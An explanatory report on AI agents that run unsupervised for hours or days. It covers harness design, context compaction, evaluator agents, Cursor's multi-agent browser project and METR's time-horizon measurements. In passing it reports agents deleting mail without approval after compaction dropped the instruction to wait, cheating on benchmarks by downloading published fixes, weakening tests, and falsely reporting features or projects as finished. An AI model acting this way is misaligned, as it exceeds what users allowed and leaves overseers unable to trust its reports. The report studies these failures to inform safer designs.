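# Long unsupervised runs by AI agents in software and research, and the risks of releasing such agents quickly

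## What it means for a model to work unsupervised for hours or days

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. It takes an action, receives the result and takes another, until it stops or somebody stops it. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes the early pattern as a single sitting in which a person typed a goal into a chat window and watched the agent call a few tools. Companies now sell models for much longer assignments. The AI company Anthropic reports on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that in its own tests the model worked for days on loosely specified engineering problems and directed hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

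Agents on such assignments write software, run experiments and analyse data, often with nobody monitoring them. A person who checks only at the end cannot catch a mistake while the agent is still working, and may have trouble finding it afterwards among thousands of steps.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model predicts text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models write both essays and computer programs this way.

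The model itself is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that developers set by training. In the first stage, they train the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books, code and conversations. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this simple exercise works so well because a model has to absorb grammar, facts and basic procedures to predict well across all that material, and because nobody needs to label the data by hand.

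On its own, a model can only write text. To let it act, a developer describes tools to it in words and sets a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from 2024, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). The guide uses "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses the next step, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the sequence beforehand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as one.

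In a hypothetical example, a programmer tells an agent at six on a Friday evening to rewrite a 40,000-line program in another programming language, then goes home. The agent works for 30 hours, until midnight on Saturday, and takes 3,000 actions, about one every 36 seconds. Nobody checks the work until noon on Sunday.

A few minutes of that Saturday might go like this. The agent runs the program's tests in the new language, and eleven fail, nine of them involving dates. The model writes a couple of sentences about how the two languages number the months, then requests an edit to one file. The software makes the edit. The agent runs the tests again, and two still fail.

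Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a paper on training coding agents, write this cycle down formally. At step t the working environment (files, installed programs and so on) is in some state eₜ, and the model has in front of it a record hₜ of the work so far. Three things then happen:

- aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). The model π chooses what to do, given the record.
- (eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | eₜ, aₜ). The tools carry it out, which changes the environment and returns an observation, oₜ₊₁.
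- hₜ₊₁ = Update(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). Software adds the action and the observation to the record, and may trim it.

The first line matters most for long runs because the model chooses its actions from the record, not directly from the environment. If the agent deletes a file and the deletion later drops out of the record, the model won't know the file is gone until a later action happens to reveal it.

The software that does all this is called the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests to the machines that execute them. Other writers call it a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". A harness can also store notes, restart the model after a crash and determine when the work is done.

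The harness's hardest task is managing the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Large windows hold around a million tokens. If each action in the invented job adds 1,000 tokens of requests and output, the record fills such a window after 1,000 actions, at four on Saturday morning, with two thirds of the work still to do. From then on, the harness must leave something out. It can use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary, but Anthropic admits that it is difficult to know in advance which details later steps will need.

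### Training on tasks that a machine can check

Learning to predict text is not enough to make a model good at 3,000-step jobs, so developers add much of that skill in a second stage called post-training, particularly through reinforcement learning. The model tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. People can supply the rewards by rating answers. For mathematics and code, a computer can often supply them instead, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, lists this method separately as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

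To train a coding agent, developers have it attempt a task in a working software environment. A checking program, usually the task's own tests, examines the final result, and the outcome is used to update the model. This is difficult for long tasks because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a single attempt can take hours and the reward is usually all or nothing, so one wrong patch after hours of correct work can score zero.

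A common training method, GRPO, makes this worse. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and, in essence, trains the model on the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, even if most of the steps were good. This wastes computing time, and it is most likely to happen on the hardest tasks.

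Liu and colleagues' remedy is to save both the files and the agent's record after every turn. When an attempt fails, the same model reviews it together with the test results, picks an earlier point and continues from there. They tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, with three sets of long coding tasks. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate on one set from 62.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on the other two, from 37.2% to 33.6% and from 49.4% to 39.3%. With restarts from saved points, all three rates rose, to 84.3%, 40.7% and 64.0%. This is only one model of moderate size, and the largest developers may train quite differently, but the results suggest that more training on checkable tasks does not automatically improve ability on long ones.

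A second weakness is that the checks themselves can be wrong. A test oracle is whatever the agent or the training procedure uses to judge whether work is correct, such as a set of tests or a reference to compare against, and the rewards are only as reliable as the oracle. *CodeMidas* (2026), another paper on training coding agents, cites two earlier findings: researchers who expanded a set of tests found wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and others documented incorrect patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. Training a model with such tests rewards it for some incorrect work.

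In the invented job, the agent has an excellent way to check its work because the old program still runs. It can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs, thousands of times, without asking anyone. This is much of the reason it is tempting to leave the job running over a weekend. The comparison doesn't show whether the new code is readable, or whether it handles inputs that nobody thought to try. Anthropic made the general point in its 2024 guide that automated tests help verify that code works, but people still need to review whether it fits the wider requirements of the system.

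### Five measures of length

People tend to confuse five quantities when they describe how much was left to an agent. The length of time it worked, as in "the agent worked for 30 hours", is one of them, but for most purposes it isn't the most useful.

Time on the clock is how long the run lasts, and it depends heavily on the speed of the machines. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly. At best, this would cut the weekend job from 30 hours to 12, with the agent doing exactly the same work.

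One measure of a task's size is the time a skilled human would need to do it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, uses this measure for its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) states that the time horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, though readers often take it for that. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. The weekend job falls between a single long task and a collection of short ones. A programmer might need 600 hours for it, but only some parts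 of the program would split neatly among several programmers.

The number of actions is a better guide to how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Counting turns can understate this number, because a model can request several tool uses in one turn.

The unsupervised interval is the time, or the number of actions, between one human check and the next. It can be far shorter than the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, so a run of several hours may contain no interval longer than one step. The interval can also be longer than the run. In the invented job, the agent stopped at midnight on Saturday, and any damage went unnoticed for another twelve hours.

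The last measure is the number of agents working in parallel. One agent can start others, often called subagents, and give them parts of the work. This distorts the other measures. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code works before it stops, and warned that subagents and more capable models both shorten that time because the same work gets done sooner. The time could therefore fall even as agents do more work that no one is watching.

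The jobs and figures in this table are all invented.

| Job | Time on the clock | Skilled human's time | Actions | Longest unsupervised interval | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a 40,000-line program to another language over a weekend | 30 hours | 600 hours | 3,000 | 42 hours, 3,000 actions | 1 |
| Check every ten minutes whether a website is up | 60 hours | 2 hours, in 20-second pieces | 360 | 60 hours, 360 actions | 1 |
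| Find one obscure fault while a programmer approves each command | 40 minutes | 6 hours | 50 | under a minute, 1 action | 1 |
| Sort 10,000 customer letters by subject | 15 minutes | 500 hours, in 3-minute pieces | 10,000 | 15 minutes, 10,000 actions | 200 |

The website check is trivial, though it lasts twice as long as the weekend job. The letters take only a quarter of an hour, but the agents take more than three times as many actions as in the weekend job before anyone looks. A team of a thousand agents, each working at the weekend job's pace of 100 actions an hour, would take 100,000 actions during a one-hour lunch break.

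To judge what can go wrong before a person can step in, the first things to ask are how long the agent runs unsupervised and how many actions it takes in that time. The time a person would need for the same task is more relevant to whether the agent is likely to succeed.

### Public release and internal deployment

The program in the invented job could belong to a bank that rents the model over the internet, or to the company that built the model. The bank depends on a public release, in which a developer opens a model to outside customers or publishes its weights for anyone to download, but the developer can use its own model without one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used this way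 first.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) count a system as deployed once it performs tasks and produces something of value, even if its only users work for the developer. Until then, while people are still building it, the system is in development. This seems the right place to draw the line, because an agent that wrecks a program does the same damage to it at the developer as it would at a bank.

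The stakes can be higher when a company uses an agent internally. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch the training of other models. Developers have a reasonable argument that they know their users, who are employees, and control the environment. This addresses misuse, but it does much less to address the risk that an agent misreads its instructions, which doesn't depend on who typed them. There are also no customers to complain about a failure and no outside researchers to notice it, so the public learns of it when the company chooses to disclose it.

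Lawmakers have only partly settled whether rules on deploying AI cover a company's internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper found that new laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. They also found that a proposed federal act would have enforced its rules only on systems released outside the company.

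In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports that it gave some of its staff limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not captured. It paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited internal access.

Unlike OpenAI, the programmer in the invented job cannot pause the agent between Friday evening and Sunday noon. Any safeguards for the program must therefore be in place before the programmer goes home, and the organisation must already have good reason to trust the agent alone with the program for 42 hours.

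## How software around the model keeps it working

When the hypothetical weekend job fills its context window early on Saturday, nobody is awake to help, so the harness has to shorten the record without losing anything important. It also needs some way to check whether the work is good and whether the job is finished.

### Compaction and what it loses

Harnesses typically trigger compaction when the context window is 90 to 95% full. The model usually writes the summary itself, then continues from it in an otherwise empty window. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction shortens the context by 90 to 99%, so the weekend job's million tokens would shrink to between 10,000 and 100,000.

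Compaction lowers benchmark scores surprisingly little. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs and train small language models in the same open-source harness. When compaction was forced at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, compared with roughly once or twice at 380,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well either way. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 out of 1 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at higher ones. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, but its explanation is plausible: agents keep their code and results in files, which they can reread after a summary leaves them out.

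Instructions often exist only in the record. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had explicitly asked the model to preserve constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so it can't recover a rule once a summary omits it. The missing rules don't explain why agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first summary.

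An experiment with an email inbox shows more direct harm. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest messages for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

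The two papers report very different rates of loss. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints, whereas Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% in 44 real coding sessions. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of a leading coding agent would see, because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models with freely available weights and inserted the constraints into long conversations about other things. In those coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The weekend agent could well forget that the programmer had told it not to touch the payments folder, even though it would probably remember that it was rewriting a program.

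Fairly simple remedies can help. Wang and colleagues had separate software extract the constraints and attach them to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that always keeps the original assignment intact. It first replaces bulky old tool outputs with short placeholders, and summarises only if the record is still too long. This was the most efficient of the methods they compared, though keeping the assignment intact wouldn't protect a rule that the user adds halfway through.

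Storing the full record for the agent to consult later helps less than one might expect. Fan and colleagues' agents rarely used the tool for retrieving old outputs, and saving the record to a file didn't raise scores in Salle and colleagues' tests. One likely reason, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, is that nobody can detect an error in a summary from the summary alone, so an agent whose summary left out a rule has no particular reason to look for it in the record.

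### Notes, saved versions and fresh sessions

A harness can also have the agent write down what matters before its context window fills. Anthropic built its first published design for long runs around such notes, using an initialising agent followed by a series of coding sessions. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff members (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes the steps.

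The initialising agent runs once. It turns a request such as "build a clone of Slack" into a list of features, each with testing steps and marked as not yet passing. It also writes a progress file and a script that starts the application, and it sets up a repository in Git, a program that saves successive versions of files. Each saved version is called a commit.

A coding agent then starts with an empty context window. It reads the progress file, launches the application and checks that it still works. It chooses one feature that hasn't passed, builds it, tests it in a web browser, commits the code and marks the feature as passing. If any features remain, the harness starts another session, again with an empty window.

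*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's original post, lists the failures behind these rules. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half-written. Agents in later sessions found a partly built application and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

The notes can introduce errors. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the initialising agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to implement any design mistakes in that list. Agents can also damage the notes. Anthropic kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. Anthropic also describes a process called "dreaming", which it says helps its model organise its memory and correct mistakes.

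Saved versions in Git let an agent undo changes to files, such as a deleted function, but not unsend an email or recover customer records it deleted from a live database. Restoring an old version can also hide a failed approach. If an agent goes back to the last commit after a failure and its session then ends, the files won't show that the approach was tried, and the agent may try it again in the next session. Prabaker recommends a timestamped log of what the agent tried and whether it worked. Fan and colleagues' harness has a cruder safeguard that reminds the agent to change course after several identical actions in a row, but this would miss an agent that tries the same bad idea in slightly different ways.

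A crash can end a run too. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores a log of every event outside both the context window and the harness, so a replacement harness can read the log and resume from the last event. Anthropic adopted this design after an earlier version kept everything in one place, where any failure meant losing the whole session.

Starting afresh had another advantage over compaction, at least with some older models. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Starting with an empty context window stopped this behavior, whereas summarizing the earlier work did not. However, starting afresh took more time and tokens, and each new session relied heavily on what the last one had written down.

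Osmani says a developer can build a working version of the basic software around a model in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that commercial products mainly add recovery, security and monitoring. Anthropic had a team of agents build a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions, using progress notes and tests.

### Checking the work and deciding when to stop

The weekend agent can check its work against the old program. Most projects have no such reference, so the agent relies on written tests, ideally with error messages that help it fix mistakes. It can often edit those tests too.

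An agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the program or by weakening the test. Anthropic's first design tries to prevent weakened tests by telling coding agents to change only whether each feature is marked as passing, not the test steps, according to a guide by the training company JR Academy. The JSON format doesn't stop an agent from disobeying this instruction, so tests that the agent has no permission to change would be safer.

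Even tests that are run honestly can miss a great deal, such as a button that looks finished but does nothing, an example from Prabaker and Wilson. Passing a test also doesn't show how the agent reached its solution. In early runs of a coding benchmark for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents had internet access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

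The harness also needs a stopping rule. It could end the run when the model stops requesting tools, but models often stop too soon. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long optimisation tasks, found that models in one harness tended to submit their work prematurely, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to tell them to keep working. A plugin for Claude Code goes further by sending the agent back to work each time it tries to stop, until it declares the task complete in an agreed form or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

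Without the maximum, an agent with an impossible task could keep running until the money ran out. Failed runs already tend to be longer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding benchmark, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and harness.

OpenAI's advice for its coding agent, Codex, combines notes, tests and a stopping rule. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes a run in which GPT-5.3-Codex worked for about 25 hours on a design tool, using 13 million tokens and producing around 30,000 lines of code. Choi set the run up with four files:

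- a specification, with a "done when" list of checks
- a plan, divided into milestones small enough to finish and test one at a time
- instructions for how to work, including keeping each change narrow
- a running account of progress, decisions and known problems

If a check failed, the agent had to repair the fault before starting the next milestone. Among other things, the finished tool let several people edit a design at once, but Choi says it was not ready for production. Choi credits the files with keeping the agent on course. That may be right, but the post describes only one run and doesn't compare it with one in which the agent lacked the files.

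### Why Anthropic added a separate evaluator

Anthropic's next design had a separate agent judge the work. Agents asked to assess their own output tended to praise it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator built on the same kind of model also tends to judge generously, but Anthropic found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

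The design has three roles. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail because a mistake there would spread through the later work. A generator writes the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would.

Before each feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, then exchanges files with the evaluator until they agree. One agreement, for a video game's level editor, contained 27 criteria. The evaluator grades the work, and if any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator tries again. The evaluator doesn't see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker says the team tried sharing it but preferred not to, because the evaluator can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

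Anthropic gave this three-agent harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, though one wall was too high to jump. The harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, over twenty times as much as the single agent.

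Even that result took several rounds of work on the evaluator. Early versions found real bugs, but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer repeatedly read the logs, looked for judgments a person would have made differently and rewrote the instructions.

The evaluator clearly caught important faults, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from it. The harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, and Anthropic describes only one request. A single agent with a $200 budget and instructions to keep testing might have fixed the keyboard too.

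When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed parts of the harness one at a time. The new model could build for more than two hours without having the work divided into features, and the evaluator didn't have to run until the end of a build. The simplified harness made a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, which the presenters judged to be poor. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for on work at the edge of what the model can do, but not on work the model already does reliably.

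Wilson adds that the full pattern suits new applications best. An existing program has its own conventions, and would need substantial testing and customisation.

### Cursor's browser

Anthropic's designs use a handful of agents. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, set hundreds to work on a single web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes several ways of organising them that failed.

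A lone agent using Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and kept announcing success far too early. Lin then gave agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't take the same task. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or wrote to the file without it, and twenty of them achieved about as much as one to three would have. Dropping the locks reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser.

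The next design used separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This worked better, but the slowest worker held up the others, and the plan couldn't change until the next round. Lin therefore had the executor do the planning too, but this overloaded it. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

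In the final design, planners write no code. One planner is responsible for the whole project and can delegate an area to a subplanner, which can delegate in turn. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers, and sends back a report that includes any doubts or departures from the plan. In Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. The final design described in the later account has no judge. Lin also removed an "integrator" that checked all the work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it.

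The system ran for a week without intervention and took 10 million actions, an average of about 60,000 an hour. Wilson Lin told Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Lin also said in the interview that once the system had started, people could stop it but not steer it.

Working at this speed meant accepting some broken code. When Lin required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin then let small errors through, expecting another agent to fix them soon, and says the error rate stayed low and steady. Code produced this way needs a final clean-up before anyone uses it. Choi instead required every failure to be fixed before work continued, which is easier with one agent because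 no others have to wait.

Ordinary development tools became a bottleneck too. Hundreds of agents compiling code at once overwhelmed the disks, and the locks that programs such as Git rely on, which barely affect a single user, are a serious problem for hundreds. Anthropic replaced its version-control system after reaching a similar limit when the number of code changes it merged each day grew more than tenfold.

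The browser, FastRender, came to more than a million lines of code. At its announcement in January 2026, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon fixed both, and Willison got the browser working (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work because agents had switched it off while they were still building its engine.

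Critics objected most to the description "from scratch", since the agents had used existing software for some page layout and for running JavaScript. Willison thought the obvious display errors showed that FastRender was more than a wrapper around an existing browser engine. Lin blamed the borrowing on the instructions, which hadn't said what the agents must write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed forbidden libraries. Lin also admitted that the first version had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser.

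One sceptic responded by building a simpler browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries (Rust is the programming language of both projects) and could display web pages. A person directed that agent throughout, so the experiment was different, but it suggests that a million lines is a poor measure of what Cursor's agents achieved. FastRender is more useful as evidence that many agents can keep working on one codebase for a week without the project collapsing.

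Cursor also used agents on its own product, where they spent over three weeks moving the code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed early automated checks but, in Lin's words, "still needs careful review".

### How much comes from the harness

On ordinary coding benchmarks, the choice among well-made harnesses seems to matter little. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. They also repeated runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Most of the differences they could measure precisely were within five percentage points.

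The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues used, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found pass rates within 8 points of each other but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

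Most tasks in these benchmarks fit in a modern context window. The harness matters much more when the record doesn't fit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a window of about 20,000 tokens and compared two harnesses. One supplied the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. Of 169 tasks, the model fully solved 43 with the first harness and 72 with the second.

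The effect is even larger in puzzle games. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and using compaction instead of dropping old messages, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found the same pattern with a newer model. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 98.6% with retained reasoning and compaction, at about a third less cost.

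Another recent design does without a long conversation. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that writes a game's whole history to a file and starts a new agent whenever it needs more moves. The agent searches the file and writes small programs to analyse it. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% this way, compared with a listed score of 30.16% without the harness. Strands may have used the 25 public games, in which case the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Unlike Fan and colleagues' coding agents, these agents made good use of stored history, probably because the file was their only memory.

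A model can also score well because the designer of its harness has already solved part of the problem. The news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark, according to the site's article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

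Better models make some parts of a harness unnecessary. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer needed to restart the agent with an empty context window, and with Opus 4.6 it no longer needed to divide the work into features. Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool helped weaker models solve more tasks, but mainly made stronger ones cheaper to run.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that the parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to disappear, while those that separate roles or manage context may last. Tests that the agent can't change and limits on its spending probably belong to the second group. A more capable model may need fewer reminders to finish the weekend job, but on Sunday the programmer would still want better evidence that the new program works than the agent's own report.

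## How the length of task a model can finish is measured

The programmer in the invented job would like to know, before going home on Friday, how likely the agent is to finish. The best-known attempt to answer such questions is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

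For most of 2026, METR calculated horizons from a couple of hundred tasks, and it had only estimated how long a person would take on most of the longest tasks. Re-analyses have mostly confirmed that horizons are growing very quickly, but they give much less reason to trust any single horizon, particularly a recent one.

### From tasks to a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to perhaps 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

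METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they work in the same computing environment as the agents and follow the same instructions. They can search the web, but on most tasks they are not allowed to use AI assistants. Each task typically gets about four attempts.

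METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the failed attempt is excluded and the task's human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. It usually passes the short tasks and fails more of the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

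P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The logarithms mean that going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten to twenty. The formula is simpler when written as odds:

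P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^b

METR also reports a 95% confidence interval for each horizon, which shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs. METR redraws the tasks and runs at random many times, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

The logistic curve is used for convenience and is not based on a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to the mathematical programming problems on the Project Euler website. It also tried a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task, as it would if the agent had a constant chance of failing at every moment. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

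### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, or 870 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope follows from the two published figures:

4 = (870 / 63)^b

b = ln 4 / ln(870 / 63) = 1.386 / 2.625 ≈ 0.53

The curve gives a probability of success for a task of any length, such as 94% for a five-minute task, 58% for an eight-hour task and 12% for the 600-hour weekend job. The last figure is not very reliable, because METR's suite contains no tasks close to 600 hours long.

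With such a shallow slope, doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by only about 31%. The shallow slope also means that the curve gives a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds or less. METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

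Even the 80% horizon can be misleading. METR acknowledges that it isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task.

The choice of slope can make a large difference to the estimated 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for the older GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.81. If Claude Opus 4.6 had the same slope, its 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 1 hour 3 minutes.

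Some evidence favors using one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models. Their version with a common slope predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's version did on 11 of 12 measures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further and argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

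In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique for keeping fitted curves from becoming too extreme, and this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The correction probably explains why *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post by a METR employee, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours.

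### How the estimates have moved

To calculate a trend, METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its more exact figure is 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223.

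In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

The new tasks made recent progress look faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), and for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The long-run estimate stayed at about seven months, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

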